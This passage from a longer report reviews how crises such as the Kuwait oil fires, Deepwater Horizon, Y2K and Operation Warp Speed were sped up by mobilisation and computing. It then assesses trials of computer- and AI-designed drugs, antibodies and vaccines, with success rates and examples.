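| 1943 | 21 | 182,000 |
| 1944 | 1,663 | 670,000 |
| 1945 | More than 6,800 | 719,000 |

Penicillin output rose almost 80-fold in a year, but only after two years of work on the process. Construction and equipment limited how quickly rubber production could grow, and engineers did their calculations with slide rules. The government also made the existing stock of rubber last longer. It rationed petrol nationwide from December 1942, mainly to save tyres, and imposed a speed limit of 35 miles an hour.

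### Burning wells and a blowout under the sea

In early 1991, retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Specialists knew how to put out a burning well and cap it, but they had never faced so many at once. Early estimates of the time needed ranged from two to five years. Firefighters put out the last fire on 6 November, about eight months after the war ended.

The first crews made slow progress because soldiers had to clear mines and engineers had to bring heavy equipment and large amounts of water into a desert. They pumped the water from the sea through pipelines that had carried oil the other way. Kuwait then hired more teams, 27 in the end, which worked on different wells at the same time. The firefighting cost about $1.5 billion. The early estimates seem to have allowed too little for how much faster the work would go with more crews, water and practice.

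Scientists used computers mainly to predict what the smoke would do. Carl Sagan and others warned that it might rise high enough to disrupt the Asian monsoon. Other researchers' simulations suggested a mostly regional effect, and aircraft measurements supported that result.

The Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010 involved only one well, but it was under 1,500 metres of water. The rig exploded on 20 April, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP, which operated the well, had no equipment ready to close it at that depth. Its engineers first lowered a steel dome over the leak, but icy crystals of gas and water clogged it. Then they pumped in heavy mud, but the oil pushed it back out. On 15 July they closed the well with a capping stack, a set of valves fitted on top. BP had been drilling two relief wells since May in case the other methods failed, and the first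 reached the blown-out well in September.

BP lost time because it had to design and build equipment during the emergency and didn't know how much oil was escaping, not because it lacked money. It spent about $14 billion on the response and clean-up. Officials first estimated that 1,000 barrels a day were escaping, then 5,000, but the final government estimate was more than 50,000. Staff of the presidential commission that investigated the spill thought the low estimates had hindered planning, especially for the attempt to stop the flow with mud.

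Calculation had its greatest effect just after the capping stack closed. The pressure in the well was lower than expected, which could have meant that oil was leaking into the surrounding rock, and officials considered reopening the well. Paul Hsieh, a government scientist, spent the night building a computer model of the oil reservoir. It showed that an intact well could have pressure this low if the reservoir had lost a lot of oil. The officials kept the well closed, which kept about 50,000 barrels of oil a day out of the sea.

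After the 2010 blowout, four oil companies committed $1 billion to a shared system with capping equipment ready for use. A similar blowout should now take weeks to stop, because the companies have already done the work that caused much of the delay last time.

### A repair with a fixed deadline

The Year 2000 problem had an unusually clear deadline. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers had warned about this since at least the 1970s, but most organisations began serious work only in the second half of the 1990s. A common estimate of the worldwide cost is $300 billion, about a third of it in the United States.

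Software tools helped a great deal by searching millions of lines of code for dates. But managers often found that testing took half the effort or more, because each corrected program still had to exchange dates with the programs it worked with. Many programmers saved time by keeping two-digit years and setting the program to read, for example, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019. This created a new deadline, and a few programs that nobody had replaced failed in January 2020.

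Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy also had few problems despite spending much less, but those countries relied less on old custom-built programs, and organisations that started late could install updates that suppliers had already made for other customers. Some of the money was probably wasted, but nobody knows how much. The fixed date helped managers set priorities and get budgets, which operators facing React2Shell had little time to do.

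### How Operation Warp Speed shortened the wait

On 15 May 2020 the US health and defence departments launched Operation Warp Speed, aiming to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. By then, Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech had already designed their vaccines and begun testing them in people. Developing a vaccine typically takes about ten years or longer, according to *COVID-19* (2020) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

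Companies saved time by making vaccines in bulk while the trials were still running. They would normally wait, because they have to throw the doses away if the trial fails. If half of all candidates fail, manufacturing early roughly doubles the production cost of each vaccine that works, but the doses are ready as soon as regulators authorise it. The US government accepted much of this risk. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) puts the programme's commitments at about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Congress's main relief law that year cost more than $2 trillion, so ending the pandemic even slightly sooner could justify the expense.

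Pfizer, by contrast, received a purchase guarantee. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised its vaccine. Pfizer paid for development itself and would have lost that money if the vaccine had failed, but it knew it would have a buyer if the vaccine succeeded.

The companies also overlapped the phases of their trials. One told GAO that it would normally spend six months reviewing Phase II data before starting Phase III, but this time took three weeks. At least three of the six companies in the programme began human trials before finishing certain animal studies. They relied on results from earlier vaccines of the same type or ran the animal studies alongside the human trials. All six still gathered safety data from a small group before giving the vaccine to thousands of people.

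To save time, one company didn't look for the lowest effective dose of its vaccine, and it recognised that it might be giving people more than they needed. If half the dose would have worked, the same amount of vaccine could have protected twice as many people while supplies were short.

Once regulators had authorised the first vaccines, production limited supply. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, about a fifth of the 300 million. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week, and there were too few facilities for filling vials. The government gave 18 supply contracts priority over other customers' orders, sped up visas for foreign technicians, and arranged to lend 16 defence staff to two plants that were short of trained quality-control workers.

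Officials used software to divide the doses among the states, but in December 2020 they promised more than they could deliver. General Gustave Perna, who ran the programme's logistics, apologised for counting doses that were not yet cleared for release. Better software might have prevented the mistake, but the doses would still have had to pass their checks.

Warp Speed supported six vaccine candidates based on three technologies, and regulators had authorised three of them by August 2021, when GAO stopped updating its tracker. If the government had picked one of the six at random, it would have had a 50 per cent chance of having an authorised vaccine by then. Picking two would have raised the chance to 80 per cent, and picking three to 95 per cent. Officials could not have known these odds in 2020, but the result shows why they were right to fund several candidates even if some failed.

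### What remained after the emergency

The US government dissolved the successor to Operation Warp Speed at the end of 2021 and gave its work to the health department, according to Inside Government Contracts' *New GAO Report HHS Faces Outstanding Issues as It Assumes Vaccine Responsibilities* (2022). Planned spending on preparing for the next pandemic shrank from a $65 billion Biden administration proposal to a $30 billion budget request, and then to $2.7 billion in a bill before Congress, according to Slow Boring's *Omicron is a reminder of how little we're doing on pandemic prevention*.

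In 2025 the government also cut support for messenger RNA (mRNA), the technology behind the fastest vaccines. In May it revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird-flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August the health department, HHS, announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop countermeasures. The department let some late-stage contracts finish and left other uses of mRNA alone.

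Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections". Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* reports that scientists called the official reasons factually incorrect. Protection against COVID-19 infection did fade within months, but protection against severe illness held up much better. The decision also makes an emergency response somewhat slower, because manufacturers of the whole-virus vaccines that HHS prefers have to grow the virus first.

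The cuts affected other types of vaccine too. Vaxart (2026), which is testing a COVID-19 vaccine pill that doesn't use mRNA, says that an order from BARDA on the same day roughly halved enrolment in its trial. Companies may doubt that the government will keep its promises the next time it asks them to invest before they have trial results.

BARDA's overall budget has so far held steady. The *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* from its parent agency, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), shows that BARDA received $1.015 billion for 2025 and $1.05 billion for 2026. The president asked for $654 million for 2027. About $105 million of that reduction would move to another budget line to pay staff, so the real cut would be about $290 million, or 28 per cent. A U.S. House committee's bill would instead give BARDA $1.06 billion. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations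 Endgame* (2026) reports that the Senate had passed none of the 2027 spending bills by late November, and that a temporary law was keeping spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December.

A steady budget may still be much too small. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports the agencies' estimate that BARDA needs $33.2 billion over three years. It would get $5.3 billion if funding stayed flat, a figure that evidently covers more than BARDA's budget line. Agencies have an obvious reason to ask for more, but even half the amount they want would triple the budget.

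BARDA is still starting new projects. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) reports that BARDA raised a prize fund to $150 million for antivirals that are each meant to work against several viruses in the same family, such as dengue and Zika. The U.S. Department of War's *Interagency Agreement* with the National Institutes of Health moves health research money to the Pentagon for drugs, diagnostic tests and protective equipment.

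Funding that does last may remain focused on the threat that prompted it. After someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, US spending on biodefence rose roughly tenfold within four years. In 2021, a congressional investigation found that anthrax vaccine had taken up nearly half of the national stockpile's budget for a decade.

### Computing a warning in advance

Weather forecasting is the clearest case of more computation giving people earlier warning. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes, enter the latest measurements, and calculate how conditions in each box will affect its neighbours. Meteorologists commonly estimate that forecasts have gained about a day of lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast is now about as accurate as a five-day forecast was ten years ago.

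Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the errors in US government temperature forecasts with the computing power available to make them. The average error in forecasts made three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drop in error of about a third of a degree.

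In their data, forecasting one day further ahead adds roughly half a degree to the error. Offsetting that to gain a day takes about 30 times as much computing power. The US weather agency's computing capacity grew by 48 per cent a year, and at that rate it multiplies by 30 in just under nine years, which fits the common estimate well.

Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explains 94 per cent of the variation in error for three-day forecasts and 73 per cent for seven-day forecasts. "Explains" here means only that the two changed together. Many other things that improved steadily over those decades, such as satellite coverage, might also correlate strongly with forecast error. As evidence of cause, they cite tests in which forecasters let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and check whether the forecast improves. These tests show that more computing helps, but they don't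 show that it caused 94 per cent of the improvement.

AI models can now produce good weather forecasts with much less computing power and energy. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put one into regular service in February 2025. It reported that the model beat its conventional model by up to 20 per cent on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy. The US weather agency introduced its own AI models that December. It reported that one uses 0.3 per cent of the computing power its conventional equivalent needs, and that a system combining many AI forecasts gives useful predictions 18 to 24 hours further ahead than the older version. At the historical rate of improvement, that gain would take most of a decade, but the figure comes from the agency's own early results.

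The savings apply to running the models. Developers trained them on decades of weather records that conventional models had helped reconstruct, and each forecast still starts from a conventional analysis of current conditions. AI models may also be least accurate when warnings matter most. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) found that they tend to underestimate record heat, cold and wind. Both agencies run AI models alongside conventional ones.

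People still have to act on a warning. In November 2007 Cyclone Sidr killed about 4,000 people in Bangladesh, where volunteers had helped move well over a million people to safety. Less than six months later Cyclone Nargis killed about 140,000 in Myanmar. Indian forecasters had warned Myanmar's government two days in advance, but few people in the Irrawaddy delta had a shelter to go to, and many never heard how dangerous the storm would be. The storms and coastlines also differed, so preparation may not explain the whole difference in deaths.

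### Mobilisations that failed

Penicillin, Kuwait and Warp Speed are well known because they worked, so they make mobilisation look more reliable than it is. The guayule project is much less well known. During the Second World War, the US government planted some 30,000 acres of this desert shrub to produce natural rubber. The project yielded about 1,400 tons in total, less than synthetic rubber factories made in a day in 1944.

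Mobilisation can also outlast its purpose. In 1980, after a sharp rise in oil prices, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support the production of 500,000 barrels of substitute fuel a day by 1987. Oil prices then fell, the projects became uneconomic, and Congress abolished the corporation after about five years, when it had achieved very little.

The search for an HIV vaccine failed for a different reason. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but governments and companies have since spent billions of dollars without success. The wartime programmes and the Kuwaiti firefighters began with a method that already worked on a small scale, and the COVID-19 developers had promising animal results from related viruses. HIV researchers had much less to build on because the virus changes constantly and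 people's immune systems almost never clear it. They still don't have a vaccine worth manufacturing, so more factories wouldn't have helped them, but better computational design might.

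## Trials of computer-designed drugs, antibodies and vaccines

Researchers have used computers to design or choose many countermeasures, and they have tested several of them in people. However, nobody has yet designed an HIV vaccine that works, with or without a computer.

### How computers design a molecule

Most drugs, antibodies and vaccines depend on one molecule fitting another. A drug may block an enzyme that a virus needs, and an antibody may stick to the part of the virus used to enter cells. A vaccine shows the immune system a piece of the virus so that the body makes its own antibodies. Designers therefore start with the shape of the target protein. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but since 2021 researchers have been able to use AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, to predict many shapes within hours. AlphaFold is less reliable at predicting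 how two proteins fit together, particularly an antibody and its target.

Software then proposes molecules that might bind to the target. It can search a catalogue of existing compounds, alter a known molecule or generate a new one. Some generators work much like AI image generators, starting with a random cloud of atoms and adjusting it step by step until it resembles a protein attached to the target. Other programs rank the candidates by how tightly they should bind, how stable they are and how hard they would be to make. Researchers make and test the most promising ones.

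The ranking is approximate because binding strength depends exponentially on energy. An error of one kilocalorie per mole, typical of good methods, makes the estimated strength wrong by a factor of about five at body temperature. But even a rough ranking can save a lot of laboratory work. If one molecule in 1,000 binds, researchers need to test about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one that does. If software raises that share to 16 per cent, they need to test only 18.

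A molecule that binds to a virus in a dish may still break down in the body, harm the patient or fail to stop the virus. The table lists the main examples by how close they have come to protecting people.

| Countermeasure | What computing contributed | Most advanced test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford nanobodies, 2025 | Choice of mutations | Binding in the laboratory | Two of 92 bound newer variants better |
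| Livermore antibody, 2024 | Choice of mutations | Mice | Protected against early Omicron variants |
| COVID Moonshot pill | Ranking of designs | Animals | First candidate failed, backup not yet in people |
| Cambridge vaccine, 2026 | Design of the viral protein | 39 volunteers | Safe, but modest immune responses |
| SKYCovione, 2022 | Design of the particle carrying the viral protein | About 4,000 volunteers | More antibodies than an existing vaccine |
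| Ensitrelvir, 2022 | Search for a starting molecule | Large human trials | Illness about a day shorter |
| Baricitinib, 2020 | Choice of an existing drug | More than 8,000 hospital patients | About an eighth fewer deaths |

### New antibodies within days

In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub reported in *Nature* that they had used a group of AI agents to redesign nanobodies, small antibody fragments of a kind found in llamas. The agents were copies of one language model, each instructed to act in a different role, such as immunologist or critic. A human scientist set the goal and gave occasional guidance, while the agents chose the software and planned the work within days. Of the 92 redesigned nanobodies, more than 90 per cent could be produced in usable form. Two bound better to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus and still bound the original. The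 team did not test whether the nanobodies protected animals.

Chai Discovery, a US company, reported in the same year that its Chai-2 model could design antibodies without starting from a known one. The company tested at most 20 designs against each of 52 targets, and about 16 per cent of the designs bound. Design and laboratory testing together took less than two weeks. With earlier methods, researchers usually had to screen thousands of designs for each target.

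However, Chai-2 found a binder for only half of the targets. If every design had an independent 16 per cent chance of binding, testing 20 designs per target would have found a binder for 97 per cent of targets. The successes must therefore have clustered on easier targets. Defenders can't choose an easier virus in an outbreak, so the success rate per target matters more to them than the rate per design. The company reported these figures itself, and they mostly measure binding.

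This kind of design could still save several weeks early in an outbreak. Researchers have usually found antibodies against a new virus in the blood of people who have recovered from it. A program that needs only the virus's genetic sequence could start before anyone has recovered.

### An antibody repaired for Omicron

Evusheld, a combination of two antibodies, protected people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines. US regulators authorised it in December 2021, but it was much less effective against the Omicron variant, which was then spreading. In *Computationally restoring the potency of a clinical antibody against Omicron*, Desautels, Arrildt and colleagues (2024) tried to redesign the antibody from which one of the two was derived so that it would work against Omicron. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which has some of the world's largest supercomputers, led the work.

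The researchers allowed up to nine changes among 25 positions in the antibody, which gave more than 10^17 possible designs. Their software predicted how well each candidate would bind to three variants, whether it would withstand heat and how closely it resembled a natural human antibody. In less than three weeks they evaluated more than 125,000 candidates, roughly one in a trillion of the possible designs. They discarded every design that another one beat on all the measures, which left 3,809. They had the capacity to test 376 of these.

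Only about 5 to 8 per cent of the 376 designs bound early Omicron variants better than the original antibody did. But the best one, with just four changes, blocked one of those variants at roughly a hundredth of the concentration the original needed. The team gave mice a single dose of it the day before exposing them to another early Omicron variant, against which the original no longer worked. It cut the amount of virus in their lungs more than 50,000-fold compared with an unrelated antibody.

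The repaired antibody failed against BQ.1.1 and XBB, which were spreading widely by the end of 2022, about a year after scientists first reported Omicron. A comparable antibody from the company Invivyd took about a year to go from its first human dose to US emergency authorisation, even though regulators accepted antibody levels in the blood as evidence that it would work. At that pace, the Livermore antibody, which took three weeks to design, would have been authorised after the virus had already escaped it.

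Regulators could move faster still for an antibody that differs from a proven one in only four places, and Desautels and colleagues hope they will. Designers could also try to anticipate mutations in the virus. When the team tested the antibody against tens of thousands of artificial variants, they found that it depended heavily on one position in the spike protein, which is mutated in BQ.1.1. With results like these, software could look for an antibody without that weakness before a variant with such a mutation appears.

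### Searching for drugs by supercomputer

By mid-January 2020, scientists in Shanghai had determined the structure of the COVID-19 virus's main protease, the enzyme that Paxlovid blocks. According to *Diamond Light Source*, they also began screening more than 10,000 compounds on computers and in the laboratory. In February, two researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer, to check about 8,000 compounds against the spike protein, and picked out 77. In March, the White House helped launch a consortium that gave about 100 projects free supercomputer time.

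None of Oak Ridge's 77 compounds became an approved treatment for COVID-19. The consortium doesn't seem to have produced one either, though many of its projects had other aims, such as understanding how the virus spreads through the air.

*Open Science Discovery of Potent Non-Covalent SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease Inhibitors* (Boby, Fearon and colleagues, 2023) describes a more thorough attempt, the COVID Moonshot. Researchers first soaked 1,495 crystals of the protease in small chemical fragments and used X-rays to find 78 fragments that stuck to the working part of the enzyme. On 18 March 2020 they asked chemists around the world to suggest ways of combining the fragments into a drug. They received more than 2,000 suggestions within a week and more than 18,000 in total.

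Software estimated how difficult each compound would be to make. Folding@home, a network of hundreds of thousands of volunteers' computers, then estimated how tightly it would bind. Its simulations gradually turned one molecule into another and added up the changes in energy. In the batches the team analysed, each compound took about 80 hours on a graphics processor. At that rate, checking 20,000 designs would take one processor about 180 years, so the work was feasible only because so many people lent their machines.

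Chemists used the predictions as advice when choosing which compounds to make. They made more than 2,400 compounds and took more than 10,000 measurements. One early design blocked half of the enzyme's activity at a concentration of 23.7 micromolar, and a later one did so at 0.36 micromolar. In a test on human lung cells, one of the best compounds needed less than a third of the concentration that Paxlovid's main ingredient did.

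It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from computing, because the team wanted a drug quickly and didn't carefully compare people with machines. The simulations suggested one change that led directly to the best series of compounds. But among the early designs, the most successful strategy was to adapt molecules that already worked against SARS.

The compounds still had a serious problem because the body removed them too quickly. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit developer that took over the work, chose an improved version in late 2022. The project's leaders said in Fierce Biotech's *'The power of open innovation for drug discovery'* that they expected to be ready for a human trial in 2025, but the drug failed in early testing. In September 2025, DNDi and its partners chose a backup that also works against the MERS virus in animals. In March 2026,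 six years after the project began, they still had to manufacture it to the standard for human use and complete formal safety studies. DNDi was also asking donors to pay for clinical development.

Pfizer took only 17 months to get Paxlovid from final molecule to authorisation. It started with a better compound than the Moonshot did, and could pay for factories and large trials before it knew whether the drug worked. The Moonshot relied at first on donated work and later on a grant of about $10 million. Much of its chemistry was done in Ukraine, where Russia's invasion in 2022 disrupted the work.

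*Discovery of Highly Potent Noncovalent Inhibitors of SARS-CoV‑2 Main Protease* (Okabe, Carney and colleagues, 2025) describes another potent compound that blocks the proteases of many coronaviruses. Researchers at Takeda and the software company Schrödinger found the starting molecule by computer. Promising designs are no longer scarce, and for drugs like these, money for safety studies and trials may now be harder to find than a good molecule.

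### A vaccine for a whole group of viruses

Researchers at the University of Cambridge and its spin-out DIOSynVax wanted a vaccine that would work against sarbecoviruses, the group that includes many bat viruses and the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. *A computationally designed antigen eliciting broad humoral responses against SARS-CoV-2* (Vishwanath, Carnell and colleagues, 2023) explains how they designed the vaccine's active component.

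Researchers compared the spike proteins of all the known sarbecoviruses and built a family tree. From the tree they calculated a version of the protein's main target region that was as close as possible to those of all the viruses. They then altered the places where known antibodies attach, and added a sugar molecule to hide a part that varies a lot between viruses, so that the immune system would concentrate on the parts that stay the same. They used software to check that the altered proteins would be stable.

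The team tested several versions in mice and chose the one that produced the best overall response against four viruses. In guinea pigs, it gave broader protection in blood tests than a nearly unaltered protein from the COVID-19 virus. The team then gave it as a booster to mice that had already received AstraZeneca's vaccine, and exposed them to the virus. All the vaccinated mice stayed healthy, including those boosted with AstraZeneca's vaccine instead, so the experiment couldn't show that the new vaccine protected better.

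The University of Southampton's *Southampton helps trial new universal vaccine technology* (2026) describes the subsequent trial as the first human test of a vaccine whose active component was designed entirely by computer simulation. "Entirely" overstates the computer's role, since people decided which parts to alter and chose which version to use based on results in mice.

The trial had 39 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 50 who had already had two or three COVID-19 vaccinations. They received two doses 28 days apart, delivered by a jet of fluid instead of a needle. Technology Networks' *AI Vaccine Research Surges as the First AI-Designed Vaccine Enters Trials* reports that the vaccine caused no safety concerns, but that immune responses were modest and varied between people. Antibodies that block the Delta and Omicron variants increased slightly. There was little activity against the original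 COVID-19 virus or the SARS virus, although covering both was a large part of the vaccine's purpose.

These results don't settle whether the design is good. The volunteers differed in their earlier vaccinations and infections, and some may have gained antibodies by catching Omicron, which was spreading during the trial. ISRCTN's *Phase I vaccine study of pEVAC-PS coronavirus vaccine*, a trial registry entry, shows that there was no randomised comparison group to help separate these effects from the vaccine's. The team also delivered the vaccine as DNA, which has often produced weaker responses in people than in small animals. The same design might do better as messenger RNA, a form in which it has already produced broad responses in mice and guinea pigs.

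According to the registry, the study ran from May 2020 to September 2024, and the results appeared in 2026. A larger second trial would be needed to show that the vaccine produces strong, broad immunity, and neither trial would show whether it prevents disease.

### What reached patients

SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine from the South Korean company SK bioscience, also has a computer-designed component. Years before the pandemic, scientists at the University of Washington designed a protein that assembles itself into a hollow ball. They later attached 60 copies of part of the coronavirus's spike protein to the outside, because the immune system responds strongly to repeated patterns. In mice, the resulting particle produced about ten times as many virus-blocking antibodies as an ordinary spike protein did, at a fifth of the dose.

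A final-stage trial of about 4,000 adults compared SKYCovione with AstraZeneca's vaccine. SKYCovione produced about three times the level of virus-blocking antibodies, and South Korea approved it on that basis in June 2022. The trial did not measure how many infections the vaccine prevented. Approval took 900 days from the publication of the virus's sequence, almost three times as long as Moderna's vaccine took. By then most South Koreans had received other vaccines, and SKYCovione's maker paused production within months because demand was low.

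Computing also helped find two drugs that benefited patients. In early February 2020 the British company BenevolentAI searched for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, using software that links facts from medical papers and databases. The company suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill that might both keep the virus out of cells and calm inflammation. US regulators authorised its use with another drug that November. In the same large British trial that had tested dexamethasone, baricitinib reduced deaths among hospital patients by about 13 per cent, probably mainly by calming inflammation.

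Baricitinib is the best evidence that a computer search can save lives during an emergency. The search took days, and developers could skip the early safety trials because doctors already knew the drug's side effects. Showing that it worked still took most of a year. Other researchers might well have tried the drug without the search, since doctors were testing many anti-inflammatory treatments.

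Ensitrelvir, a protease inhibitor like Paxlovid's main ingredient, began with a computer search of compounds held by the Japanese company Shionogi. Boby and colleagues note that Shionogi also used some of the Moonshot's openly published structures, so the Moonshot may have helped patients through a competitor's drug before it had one of its own. Japan gave ensitrelvir emergency approval in November 2022, almost three years after the virus's sequence appeared. In one trial, the drug shortened symptoms by about a day. In a later trial of people living with someone newly infected, 2.9 per cent of those who took it developed COVID-19 symptoms, compared with 9 per cent on placebo.

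### DARPA's 60-day goal

The US military's research agency, DARPA, set a much more ambitious target before the pandemic. DARPA's *Removing the Viral Threat* (2017) announced a programme to get a protective treatment to health workers within 60 days of a new virus being identified. The treatment was meant to start protecting patients within three days. Researchers would find antibodies in recovering patients, improve them and give other people genetic instructions for making them. Each team had to complete a human safety trial and five practice runs, two of them against a virus that DARPA would name only when the run began.

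One team, at Vanderbilt University, practised with the Zika virus. In 78 days it found more than 100 antibodies and showed that the best ones worked in mice and monkeys. That was extremely fast for a laboratory, but it took longer than the target and did not deliver a treatment to patients.

The COVID-19 pandemic tested the programme in 2020. AbCellera, a Canadian company in the programme, received blood from a recovered patient on 25 February. Its partner Eli Lilly gave the resulting antibody, bamlanivimab, to the first volunteer 97 days later. US regulators authorised it on 9 November, 303 days after the virus's sequence was published. That was about five times as long as DARPA's target, but still about a month ahead of the first vaccines. In April 2021 the regulators withdrew permission to use the antibody alone because new variants resisted it.

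Vanderbilt's researchers also discovered the two antibodies that became Evusheld, so the programme contributed to at least two authorised treatments even though it missed its goal. Lilly grew bamlanivimab in cells, as usual, whereas DARPA had hoped that genetic instructions for antibodies would be much faster to manufacture. Trials and production took most of the 303 days, and DARPA's plan had no way to complete either within 60 days.

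### How AI-derived drugs do in trials

Few of the countermeasures above have completed every phase of testing, so the best evidence about what happens after design comes from other diseases. A phase 1 trial mainly tests a drug's safety in a small number of people. A phase 2 trial looks for signs that it works in patients, and a phase 3 trial tests whether it works in a much larger group.

The most widely cited success rates come from Jayatunga and colleagues, who studied the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotechnology companies in 2024. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives their counts. Of 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished phase 1, 21 succeeded, or about 87 per cent, compared with a usual rate of about 40 to 65 per cent. Of ten that had finished phase 2, four succeeded, in line with the usual rate of about 40 per cent.

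With so few drugs, the true rates could be quite different. A standard calculation gives a 95 per cent range of about 69 to 96 per cent for phase 1, which is still better than usual. The range for phase 2 is about 17 to 69 per cent, so the data are consistent with AI having made drugs either much better or much worse at that stage.

IQVIA (2026), a company that collects data on clinical trials, has newer figures. Over the latest three years, AI-enabled drugs from smaller companies had a phase 1 success rate of 75 per cent, well above that of similar drugs developed without AI. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and there were too few phase 3 results to analyse. IQVIA checked that each programme had used AI, which made its sample more trustworthy but also small.

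*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for this pattern. Success in Phase 1 depends mostly on the molecule's own properties, such as whether it is toxic and how long it stays in the body, and software has become good at predicting these. Success in Phase 2 depends on whether blocking the chosen target helps patients, so even a perfectly designed molecule will fail if researchers have misunderstood the disease.

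*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes a less flattering explanation for the phase 1 results, raised by Bender and colleagues. Most AI programmes, they argue, work on familiar targets with familiar kinds of chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the outcomes come from company announcements, and that companies apply the label "AI-discovered" to drugs that involved very different amounts of AI. A fair test would compare AI-designed and conventionally designed drugs aimed at the same targets.

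Individual drugs have had mixed results. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design the molecule. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that the work before human trials took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a phase 2 trial of 71 patients at 21 sites in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 patients, so the difference could partly be chance.

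Another example is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the company Nimbus designed using Schrödinger's physics simulations. Its current owner, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that the pill had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Another company's drug had already shown that blocking the same enzyme helps people with psoriasis, so the designers mainly had to find a better molecule, which is the kind of problem computing seems to help with most.

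Many drugs have also failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists Recursion's drug REC-994, which showed limited benefit, and a lead drug from BenevolentAI whose failure was followed by large job cuts. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that the developers of DSP-1181, one of the earliest AI-designed drugs, dropped it after phase 1 even though it appeared safe. Good design doesn't guarantee safety either. IntuitionLabs' *AI Discovered Drugs Clinical Trials 2026* reports that Schrödinger stopped developing its drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two patients died from effects of the treatment.

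No AI-discovered drug had full US approval by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), though this may change soon. The lack of approvals is partly due to how long trials take. Rentosertib had been in human trials for more than four years by then, about three times as long as it took to design.

### What better candidates could save

Optimists reply that better candidates fail less often, so developers waste less time on drugs that don't work. Jayanth argues in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* that AI could eventually improve results in phases 2 and 3 as well, because many companies now use it to understand the causes of disease and choose targets. Researchers interviewed in CIDRAP's *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development* hope AI will also help them abandon poor vaccine candidates sooner.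 One of them, Lbachir BenMohamed of the University of California, Irvine, expects a much shorter wait for a vaccine in the next coronavirus pandemic.

AI could substantially increase a candidate's chance of passing trials. Suppose a candidate normally has a 50 per cent chance of passing phase 1, then 40 per cent in phase 2 and 60 per cent in phase 3, which gives it a 12 per cent chance of passing all three. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 87.5 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 21 per cent. If developers tested five independent candidates at once, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from 47 to 69 per cent. If AI also raised the phase 2 rate to 60 per cent, that chance would be 85 per cent.

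Real candidates against the same virus do not succeed or fail independently, since they may all be based on the same mistaken idea about how to stop it. Most AI-derived drugs so far are for cancer and other long-term diseases, so their success rates may not apply to drugs for infections.

This difference could favour the optimists when a virus comes from a familiar family. Researchers already know that blocking a coronavirus's protease or spike protein can protect people, so they face less of the uncertainty about targets that causes many drugs to fail in phase 2. A molecule with good drug properties is then a larger part of what developers need. Good molecules will help much less against a virus like HIV, where nobody knows what immune response a vaccine should produce.

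Better candidates mostly raise the chance that a trial succeeds. This saves time if developers would otherwise have to start again, but a successful trial still takes about as long as before unless the candidate works so well that its benefit shows up sooner.

### Simulation in trials and factories

Simulation has replaced some tests on animals. In 2008 US regulators accepted a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests for software that controls insulin pumps. Scientists understood the relationship between insulin and blood sugar well enough to model it, and had measurements from real patients to check the model against. They would initially lack both for a new virus. In 2025 regulators announced plans to replace much of the animal testing of antibodies with computer models and laboratory-grown tissue, but the antibodies would still need human trials.

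Models can also make some human trials smaller. A program trained on data from earlier patients predicts how each volunteer would do without treatment, and researchers use the prediction to remove some of the random variation from the results. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the actual outcomes, the trial needs about 25 per cent fewer people. European regulators endorsed a method of this kind in 2022. The method works best for long-studied diseases such as Alzheimer's, because a new disease has no earlier patients whose data could train the program.

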